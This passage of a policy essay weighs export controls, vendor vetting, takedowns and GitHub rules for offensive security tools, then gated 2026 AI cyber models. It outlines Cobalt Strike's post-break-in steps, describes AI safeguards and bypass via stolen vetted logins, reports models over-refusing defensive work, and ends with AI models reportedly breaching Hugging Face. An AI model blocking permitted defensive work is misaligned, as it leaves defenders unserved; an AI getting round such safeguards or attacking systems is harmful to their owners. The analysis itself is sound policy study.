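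The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, some from digital-rights groups, including a joint submission by the Open Technology Institute (2015), the Center for Democracy and Technology and others. The bureau's later summary, *Information Security Controls* (2021), lists three main complaints. Commenters said that the definitions covered more than intended, that the licences would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research.

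These were mostly predictions, because the United States never put the proposal into force. But at least one company abroad did change its plans. In September 2015 the computer company HP, which bought vulnerabilities from researchers and reported them to the makers, withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the control applied. The US government dropped its proposal and asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text, which is the best evidence that the critics were right about the wording.

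### The changes of 2017 and the American rule of 2021

Katie Moussouris, who had criticised the 2013 wording, joined the American delegation as a technical adviser. In December 2017 the members published three significant changes. They limited the control on tools to those for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than "operation" or "communication". They exempted products that only provide basic software updates. They also exempted from the control on know-how any information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to an attack, so an American researcher could explain the upload flaw to the German maker without any doubt about whether this required a licence.

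The United States adopted the revised control in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It came with a new exception for "authorised cybersecurity exports", or ACE, which lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the online edition of US regulations, as of August 2026 gives the following results:

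| Recipient of the tool | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Company or government agency in Germany | No |
| Government agency in Israel or Taiwan | Yes, apart from some work on attacks and vulnerabilities |
| Bank, insurer or civilian hospital in China | No |
| Other private company in China | Yes, unless it is for fixing a vulnerability or responding to an attack |
| Government agency in China | Yes |
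| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | Yes |

The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Security professionals already followed much the same norm for scanners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) settle several arguments from 2015. The controls do not cover exploits themselves or published software. A tester can usually take testing software abroad on a laptop under an older exception for tools of the trade. The bureau also says it would not ask a company for the technical details of a zero-day in return for a licence.

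Some defensive work still needs a licence. In one of the bureau's examples, an American specialist agrees to train the security staff of a partner company in a country such as China. Training the staff is allowed, but the partner has also invited a few government officials. The specialist has to apply for a licence because the officials would see controlled material.

The bureau expected such cases to be fairly rare. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments under the existing product categories that the rule changed, and 120 of those would have needed a licence under the new rule. The estimate is rough because these categories include a good deal of telecommunications equipment and there were no figures for intrusion tools specifically.

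The European Union put the revised Wassenaar wording into Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. The regulation goes further than Wassenaar by requiring permission to export even unlisted surveillance products when the authorities warn that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it to the authorities.

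Happe and colleagues object that both Wassenaar and the EU regulation hinder routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. That criticism was fair for the 2013 wording, but it applies less to the EU regulation because its list contains the 2017 exclusions. The time it takes to work out which exclusion covers them may still deter researchers, especially those without a lawyer.

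### Metasploit outside the United States and Canada

The ACE exception does not cover most commercial penetration-testing products, because they contain encryption and the older encryption rules take priority. Those rules have limited Metasploit's commercial editions since before the 2015 proposal.

On 19 April 2015, a month before the proposal came out, Rapid7 changed how people outside the United States and Canada could get Metasploit Pro, which it sold and offered on trial, and Metasploit Community, which was free but required a licence key. Rapid7's *Availability of Metasploit Community & Metasploit Pro Trials Outside US & Canada* (2015) told these users to request a licence and give details about themselves or their organisation. The review could take up to 48 hours. Private users would generally get a key, but foreign government agencies needed the Commerce Department's approval. In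 December, Rapid7 (2015) published a list of common mistakes that had led it to refuse requests.

Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products* cites section 740.17(b)(2) of the export regulations as the legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of encryption products under that section includes software with "penetration capabilities" that can attack or disrupt networks. Rapid7 had also cited growing regulatory pressure on intrusion software as a reason for the change, but the United States had not yet adopted the Wassenaar control.

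The restrictions never applied to the Metasploit Framework, the open-source program on which both editions are built. Rapid7 also blocks the commercial interface in some countries that are not under embargo, because US restrictions cover particular people there. Rapid7's *Prohibited Countries* tells users in those countries that they may still use the Framework, which needs no registration. A foreign intelligence agency that cannot get a key can therefore still use the exploits, though less conveniently. By Rapid7's account, however, a German city's computer department needs an American licence to test its own network with Metasploit Pro.

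This is probably the clearest evidence for the claim that restrictions mostly burden defenders, but the burden was small. Most private users waited at most two days for a key, and anyone who could not wait could use the Metasploit Framework. The limits cannot have reduced attacks much either, since attackers could use the Framework too. They may have helped Rapid7 avoid selling support and a polished product to a hostile government.

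### NSO Group on the Entity List

Security researchers opposed the 2015 proposal in large numbers, yet many of them support restrictions on commercial spyware. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group makes and sells to governments. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Researchers who examined victims' phones provided much of the evidence of its misuse.

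In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added two Israeli spyware companies, NSO and Candiru, to its Entity List, along with one company each in Russia and Singapore (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the list. NSO and Candiru had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists and others. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2021) welcomed the decision as a first step.

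The Entity List limits what a particular foreign company can buy from America, whereas the 2015 proposal would have limited what American security companies could sell to the rest of the world. Officials did not have to define intrusion software to use the list, because they named the company.

People disagreed about how much the listing would matter. BNN Bloomberg reported that John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, expected a "dramatic chilling effect" on NSO's investors. In later remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO co-founder Omri Lavie said that American companies simply had to ask permission to sell NSO their technology, and that NSO could still sell in the United States.

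NSO's behaviour suggests that the listing hurt the company more than Lavie admitted. The Office of Rep. Summer Lee (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, says that NSO went into severe financial decline after the listing and spent heavily on lobbying. The decline had other possible causes, since NSO was also facing a lawsuit from WhatsApp and bad publicity. But NSO would probably not have spent years trying to get off the list if being on it made no difference. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, was among those urging the government to keep NSO on the list.

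The listing may not last. *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that American investors have since bought NSO, and that in November 2025 the company announced David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as its new chairman. NSO has argued in court filings that American law enforcement or intelligence agencies can be expected to use Pegasus. In May 2026 Lee was still demanding that the Commerce Department explain its dealings with NSO and Friedman.

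### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to try to get other governments to agree on rules for the whole industry. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a broad term that includes spyware and hacking for hire.

In April 2025 the participants produced a voluntary code, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), which 27 countries signed. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), a report by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, found little evidence that any of the signatories had changed their behaviour. Spyware companies or their technical infrastructure were still present in seven of them, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy.

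Guidelines for commercial hacking companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, companies should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. There are no penalties for ignoring the guidelines. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026).

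Human rights groups wanted the guidelines to go further. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights organisation Access Now said the groups had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a seller disable a product remotely, and for stricter checks on customers. Two months earlier, in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) had called on governments to work towards binding, enforceable rules.

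The Record reported in 2025 that some of the companies taking part, such as the testing company NCC Group, do not sell the kind of spyware that governments use against dissidents abroad. Vendors that already ignore criticism have little reason to follow voluntary guidelines, although governments could refuse to buy from companies that break them.

### Why researchers treat spyware differently

Researchers who defend Metasploit and oppose Pegasus are consistent, because the two products differ in ways that affect whether a restriction can work.

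Pegasus is sold under contract by a company with a known name and office. The company chooses its customers and can withdraw support from them, whereas the Metasploit developers don't know who has downloaded the Framework. Tracking spyware sellers still takes a lot of work. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities connected to the market across 42 countries.

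The abuse of spyware is also well documented. In 2015 officials tried to control a whole class of products because of what some buyers might do with them, but in 2021 they could point to specific sales and victims, much as prosecutors could point to the people who had bought NanoCore from Taylor Huddleston. However, this evidence becomes available only after people have been spied on.

Finally, few defenders need spyware. A clinic might hire someone to test its website with Metasploit, but it has no reason to secretly read its patients' phones. Police forces have lawful uses for spyware, which its sellers emphasise, but restricting sales of Pegasus does not stop anyone from finding or repairing a vulnerability.

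The distinction is much less clear for the exploits that spyware uses. Pegasus depends on zero-days, and the people who find them use the same skills as any other vulnerability researcher. The trade association techUK (2025) includes vulnerability research and exploit development among the activities the Pall Mall Process covers, which could revive the 2015 dispute. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at a German policy institute, has warned against applying the same rules to spyware vendors and to exploit brokers, who buy and sell exploits. Someone who finds a flaw in a phone can report it to the maker for a bounty or sell it to a broker who supplies spyware companies. The research is the same in both cases, so a rule meant to stop only the sale to the broker has to depend on who the buyer is.

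## Cobalt Strike and GitHub: restrictions set by companies

A seller can also decide who gets a tool. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling computers after a break-in, goes only to customers its maker has checked, which makes it the closest earlier case to the AI models that companies now reserve for vetted users. Criminals obtained it anyway, and *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Mandiant, says that its main component was the malicious program Mandiant found most often in the break-ins it investigated from 2020 to 2024.

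### After the break-in

Raphael Mudge, an American programmer, released Cobalt Strike in 2012 through his company, Strategic Cyber. The software company now called Fortra bought it in 2020 and sells it for exercises in which testers imitate a skilled intruder to see whether an organisation's security staff notice. It therefore has to behave like real malware, and Fortra says the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates".

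Suppose a tester has used the upload flaw to run a program on a clinic's web server. The rest of the exercise might go like this:

1. The tester installs Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on captured machines.
2. Beacon contacts the tester's control server for orders. It uses the same kinds of traffic as web browsing or looking up a web address, so it is hard to spot.
3. On the tester's orders, Beacon copies files, records keystrokes, takes screenshots, collects passwords and scans for other machines.
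4. Beacon relays the tester's traffic, so the machine with the patient records sees a connection from inside the clinic.
5. The tester logs in to that machine with a stolen password and installs a second Beacon.

If none of the clinic's alarms go off during the test, the tester can tell the staff which steps went undetected. A ransomware gang can take the same steps, then encrypt the records and demand payment.

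### How the sellers check buyers

People have to apply for Cobalt Strike, even for a trial. Fortra looks for signs of deception, checks foreign applicants against US sanctions lists, and considers whether the applicant's type of organisation would plausibly need the product. It reports every export to the US government. The trial version is worse at evading defences than the full one. The full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates, which can help investigators work out whose copy produced them. Licences start at $3,540 per user per year, according to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*.

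Strategic Cyber once described refusing a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The request used a genuine government e-mail address, and the company did not doubt the applicant's identity, so a check of identity alone would have let it through. The company refused because it could not see why a small police department would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later, it received an oddly written reply from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". The address belonged to the department's printer, and the company concluded that someone had hacked the printer.

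The British company MDSec is stricter with Nighthawk, a rival product that needs a British export licence as intrusion software. According to MDSec's *Nighthawk*, the company sells only in the European Union and a few other countries, and asks who ultimately owns each buyer because criminals can set up shell companies. It considers trial copies on customers' own machines one of the most likely sources of leaks. So the few applicants who insist on a trial use Nighthawk on MDSec's computers and never receive a copy, much as customers use a closed AI model.

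These checks exclude some honest buyers. MDSec sells at least three licences at a time, so a freelancer hired to test a clinic's network cannot buy Nighthawk. People have attacked MDSec for this on social media, and it replies that the minimum makes vetting easier. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a comment criticising Cobalt Strike's previous owner, which restricted security companies' purchases of the tool. This is awkward because some of these companies write the software meant to detect Cobalt Strike.

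### Cracked copies and a $60,000 licence

Criminals mostly used "cracked" copies of Cobalt Strike, altered to run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency says that criminals have downloaded them from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. The training guides and videos made for paying customers also helped them, so they needed little skill or money.

In 2022 Google found 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike. Greg Sinclair, a Google security engineer quoted by Bitdefender, said they were just as powerful as the licensed product but could not easily be upgraded. Vetting still had some effect, because Fortra could improve the program for its customers and leave criminals with old copies that security products were getting better at detecting.

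Leaked chats described by Krebs on Security (2022) show that Conti, then the most profitable ransomware gang, spent months and $60,000 in 2021 getting a valid Cobalt Strike licence. About half of the money paid for the licence, and the other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti. The vetting roughly doubled the price, but the gang took in at least $180 million that year, so the purchase cost about 0.03% of its revenue. A poorer criminal might have given up or downloaded a cracked copy.

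Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reports that attackers used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service. It links ransomware families associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The figure counts attacks by those families, so the attackers may not have used Cobalt Strike in every one. Some of the attacks delayed chemotherapy and laboratory results. Microsoft also saw hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

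### The court order and Operation Morpheus

Fortra could not switch off the cracked copies, so it sought to disrupt the servers that controlled them. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave permission to do this to Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association through which healthcare organisations share information about threats. The three had sued 16 unidentified people, whom SecurityWeek describes as members of criminal groups, including Conti, and sellers of access to hacked networks. Their case rested partly on copyright, because the criminals had copied and altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

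The order let Microsoft take over the internet addresses and domain names that the servers used. A Beacon that cannot reach its server receives no commands, so the intruder loses control of the infected machine unless he has another way in. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said this would strain the criminals' resources without stopping them, and Microsoft also expected them to rebuild.

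Police targeted more of the servers in Operation Morpheus, an investigation led by the National Crime Agency that began in 2021. During one week in June 2024, police forces and companies acted against 690 addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline. The police took down some servers themselves, and they and their partners warned providers, many of which may not have known what they were hosting.

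In early 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years, and that it and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time from first detecting a copy to taking it down was now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. That is quick for an international operation, but it can still be too slow for the victim. In half of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the intruder had been inside for nine days or less when the victim found out.

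Fortra's announcement does not give the initial number of copies or the counting method, and the company has an interest in reporting success. Mandiant's figures come from break-ins its staff investigate, and they cover a longer period.

### Did attackers stop, or change tools?

Mandiant's yearly figures for Beacon show a steep fall:

| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations with Beacon | Action against cracked copies |
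|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | Morpheus investigation begins |
| 2022 | 15% | Google publishes detection rules in November |
| 2023 | 10% | Court order in March |
| 2024 | 5% | Morpheus takedowns in June |
| 2025 | 2% | Takedowns continue |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) suggests that the fall in Beacon's share since 2021 "may reflect" the success of the campaign against unlicensed copies. The timing only partly supports this. The share fell by 26 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, and half of that fall came in 2022, before the court order and mostly before Google had published its detection rules.

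Some attackers had already replaced Cobalt Strike by then. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, which covered the release of Google's rules, named Brute Ratel and DeimosC2 among the replacements. Attackers probably switched partly because Cobalt Strike's popularity had led security companies to put so much work into detecting it. In 2025 Mandiant found the backdoor from AdaptixC2, a testing framework that anyone can download, in 5% of its ransomware cases.

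Other attackers have less need for such a tool. Mandiant reports that a growing number of intruders use no malware, and that many rely on programs already in the victim's network. In ransomware cases in 2025, its investigators saw legitimate tools much more often than malware. The most common were RAR, which compresses files, and nltest, a Windows utility that intruders use to explore a network. Vetting Cobalt Strike's buyers does not make either tool harder to get.

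Ransomware fell from 21% of Mandiant's investigations in 2024 to 13% in 2025, which may explain some of Beacon's latest decline.

Cobalt Strike looks much more widely used in counts of servers. Recorded Future (2025), the data company behind the 2014 study of patching times, found that Cobalt Strike accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for offensive security tools in 2024. It was still the dominant tool of this type in 2025, according to the company's *2025 Year in Review*. Both these figures and Mandiant's can be right, because Recorded Future compares Cobalt Strike with other tools of its type, and its share can stay high while attackers use all of them less. Some of the servers may also belong to licensed testers, or to criminals whose attacks never get far enough for a victim to call Mandiant.

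The takedowns most likely sped up a decline that had already begun. They made cracked copies less reliable and forced criminals to keep replacing servers, but the criminals had free substitutes, so the fall in Cobalt Strike's use does not show that attacks fell by the same amount. None of these sources estimates how many attacks the campaign prevented.

Vetting also had a limited effect. It stopped the person behind the hacked printer from getting a trial, and it delayed Conti and made it pay more. In terms of the attacker's calculation in the study by Arora and colleagues, vetting raised the fixed cost of an attack, but that cost fell back to almost nothing for anyone who could find a cracked copy. Fortra then needed a court and several police forces to regain part of the control it had lost.

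### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, does not vet people before they download a public program. It can remove code afterwards, and one removal in March 2021 started an argument over when it should.

In March 2021, hackers were breaking into companies around the world through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server program. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, but many organisations were slow to install them. About a week later, a researcher published a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub. The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub removed it and was criticised for doing so. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the company seemed to critics to be suppressing research on its own faulty product. They also pointed out that a patch was available and that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' software.

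GitHub had a reasonable case for removing the researcher's code. The attackers who were already breaking in did not need it, but less skilled ones could have used it against servers that still lacked the patch. But the code could have spread through other websites anyway, and there is no good evidence on whether the removal prevented any attacks.

In April, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) asked researchers to comment on a proposed policy that would separate code that is doing harm from code merely stored on the site for research. GitHub adopted a revised version on 4 June. Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, acknowledged in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that people could have read the old wording as hostile to dual-use projects. The new policy expressly permits such projects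 and tells users how to appeal.

### What GitHub allows now

The policy was much the same in July 2026. GitHub allowed dual-use code and material for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumed that the people who posted it meant well. It forbade using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as data loss or downtime. For example, users could not deliver malicious programs from GitHub or use it to control compromised machines.

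GitHub may also restrict dual-use code that it would otherwise allow, but only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to distribute the code in an ongoing attack. It usually puts the code behind a login, and removes it only if it can't require one. GitHub restricts only the copy involved in the attack, lifts the restriction later where feasible, and tries to contact the project's owner.

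Applied to the flaw in the clinics' booking program, the policy would probably work like this:

| What happens | GitHub's likely response |
|---|---|
| A researcher posts a proof of concept for the upload flaw | Leaves it up |
| A criminal stores malware on GitHub and has each captured clinic server download it | Takes it down |
| A large attack campaign fetches the researcher's code directly from GitHub | May put it behind a login |
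| Criminals copy the researcher's code once and run it from their own servers | Leaves it up |

The last row describes how criminals would normally use a published exploit, so the rule prevents few attacks. The Exchange attacks had started before the researcher's code was on GitHub, and removing the code would also be hard to justify under the current wording unless attackers were fetching it from there on a large scale.

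GitHub applies a different standard to npm, its collection of components that programmers install in their own software. It regards npm as a place for running code rather than studying it, so a researcher who posts a harmful program there as an example has a weaker defence. This is reasonable because other people's programs can install npm components automatically.

A ban on exploits would have permanently taken the proof of concept away from both testers and criminals. GitHub's rule restricts testers much less. A login requirement breaks an attack script that fetches the code automatically, but a tester working for a clinic can still read the code with a free account. The rule's main weakness is that GitHub decides for itself when abuse is widespread enough to justify a restriction, even when the flaw is in a product made by its owner, Microsoft.

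## AI models with cyber abilities reserved for vetted users

Fortra checks who buys Cobalt Strike, but it cannot watch what buyers do with it. The maker of a closed AI model can check its customers and read the requests they send. Anthropic and OpenAI did both in 2026. Their ordinary models refused most hacking work, and users who passed a check got models that refused less.

### How a maker restricts a model

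A request to a restricted model meets several controls:

1. The maker's system looks up the account and the kinds of work the maker has approved for it.
2. A cyber classifier, which is a filter separate from the model, rates the request. The system can then block it, delay it or pass it to a different model.
3. The model itself may decline. Companies usually write a detailed policy and then train the model on examples of what to refuse, according to Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*.
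4. The maker keeps a record of the exchange, looks for misuse and can cut off the account.

OpenAI warns its customers that the model may still refuse an approved user's request after the filter lets it through. A company can relax a filter for one account only, but a trained refusal is part of the model, so removing it generally means training another version. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse fewer risky requests (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet*).

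### "Fix this code"

Suppose a programmer at the company that makes the clinics' booking program pastes in the upload code and tells a model to "fix this code". The model has to notice that the code accepts any file, which is finding a vulnerability, and then write a check. Preferably, it also tests the check by uploading a disguised program, which is a small exploit. A thief with a stolen copy of the code could send the same request, and nothing in it would distinguish him from the programmer. The repair would show him a flaw that remains in every clinic that has not installed the fix.

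Makers therefore look at how much of an attack the model would carry out. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with a series of requests about a piece of code, each going further than the last. Here is the same series for the booking program, with the access that each request should need under Anthropic's published rules:

| Request | The model's part in a possible attack | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
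| Find syntax errors in the upload code | None | Any account |
| Find security flaws in it | Minimal | Any account |
| Write an exploit for the flaw | Meaningful | Approval for penetration testing |
| Find clinics that run the program and attack them | All or nearly all | The same approval, and the clinics' permission |

In practice, the models do not follow the series exactly. According to Katie Moussouris, Fable 5 would fix flawed code but not review it.

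### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It chose companies, such as Amazon, that make software many people depend on (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The companies were meant to find and repair their own flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

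Later that month, Anthropic started a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals who wanted fewer refusals from its less powerful models. According to Cycode, a security company that joined, approved users could do otherwise blocked work that had a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone.

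In October the company replaced this single level with three, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the ordinary models "block most cyber work" and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
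|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

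At every level, the company prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs outside evidence of its competence, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A small firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

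The company also examines how applicants protect their accounts. Firms with Red Team Access must run background checks and use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant sign-in methods. A criminal who steals a login from such a firm bypasses the vetting and gets the model with reduced refusals, much as criminals bypassed the vetting for Cobalt Strike by using cracked copies.

Approval lets a company use the model on its own systems. A firm needs a second approval to use it on a clinic's behalf, and the clinic then usually receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

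### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, when it already had a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Shortly before, OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos. In August, OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, including analysing malware, responding to a break-in and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and writing proof-of-concept exploits. In principle, users can review and patch code without either. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid account, a verified identity and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in.

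By late November, Blue approval did not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Red approval did. An independent researcher therefore had to choose between the best model with its ordinary refusals and an older one with fewer. By contrast, Anthropic's lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model. OpenAI also requires a separate approval, beyond ordinary Red membership, for GPT-6 Cyber, released in November.

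Users of either tier may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI says that buying a contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

### How often the models refuse

Anthropic tested its access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cyber tasks. For users without approval, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The safeguards blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

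OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. In an internal test, OpenAI asked models to chain exploits, get past logins and gain greater control of a machine. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these requests, while standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. With Daybreak Blue, the figure rose only to 2%, according to Faisal.

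In both companies' tests of their own products, the tiers separated attack work from other work about as sharply as the companies intended, and the lower tiers were nearly useless to a penetration tester. But the tests used advanced requests, many of which a company would want its model to refuse from an unvetted user. Neither test measured how often the models refuse to help a hospital's security team read a suspicious file.

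That rate matters more for agents than for conversations, because a filter that looks accurate on single questions can still be a serious nuisance in long defensive jobs. If an agent needs 100 steps to investigate a break-in, and a filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping it at each step, the agent finishes without interruption only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At one mistake in 1,000 steps, it finishes 90% of the time.

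Many users have complained about blocked work, though the evidence is anecdotal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. The researcher behind AppSec Santa had work blocked one spring morning and received approval from Anthropic that afternoon, and described the safeguards as blind at first contact and "identity-aware after verification". OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that approved users still run into blocks on permitted work.

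### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Firefox is the best example of what early access to a model can do. In a single release, Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By its count, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about 20 times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Some of the increase may have come from extra staff time. Firefox still had flaws after this work, and OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6 had found at least 81 new ones.

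Glasswing's total is far larger. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, and its scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical in severity. The company thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high if the partners who answered had used the model more than the others.

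These figures count the flaws found, not how many were patched. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever. Security experts made the same point to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Firefox has paid engineers and updates itself, so a fix reaches most users soon after Mozilla writes it. But much open-source software depends on a few volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, took a month off from reviewing vulnerability reports to return to development. Having a model write the patches helps only up to a point, because its patches can introduce new flaws and someone has to check them.

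Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, looked at 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.67%. In Kenna's older data, attackers had used about 3.7% of all flaws. The Hacker News takes Garrity's result as a sign that many AI-found flaws are of little use to attackers. The rate would also be low if software makers had patched the flaws in time, which was Glasswing's purpose. Many of the 300 were also so recent that attackers had had little time to try them.

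None of this shows how much the restriction itself helped. Mozilla could have fixed the same bugs even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction helped only to the extent that attackers would otherwise have found and exploited some of those bugs before Mozilla fixed them, and nobody has measured that.

### The cost to small and foreign teams

The freelancer who could not buy Nighthawk to test a clinic's network would do little better with these AI models. As an individual, the freelancer can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but neither is meant for penetration tests. Registering as a one-person firm would help only if the freelancer also had some outside proof, such as a CVE credit, because the alternative requires two certified testers.

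Foreign defenders face limits beyond the June order. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a European company that tests power grids would have to let American officials help decide whether it may use the best tool for that work.

Applicants also have little recourse. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, but it may narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It has also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process and made them apply again.

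Jaya Baloo, the security chief of the company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access hurts small firms and public bodies most because, unlike large companies, they cannot make up for a missing tool with more staff. A model would also help them most, by replacing skills they lack. She accepts that restrictions can raise attackers' costs and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon, but she thinks policymakers underestimate how short of time and money defenders already are.

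Approved users also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as fewer filters in return for closer surveillance. Anthropic requires most of these users to let it keep their data. A tester's conversations can contain a client's unpatched flaws, so the records would be valuable to a thief. To address this, Anthropic has proposed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, 2026).

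OpenAI upset users in the autumn when it told them it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would use their data to train competitors to their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

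### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is the most awkward example for supporters of restricted access. According to Brian Williamson, a commercial model's safety rules blocked the responders' investigation, so they switched to an open-weight model.

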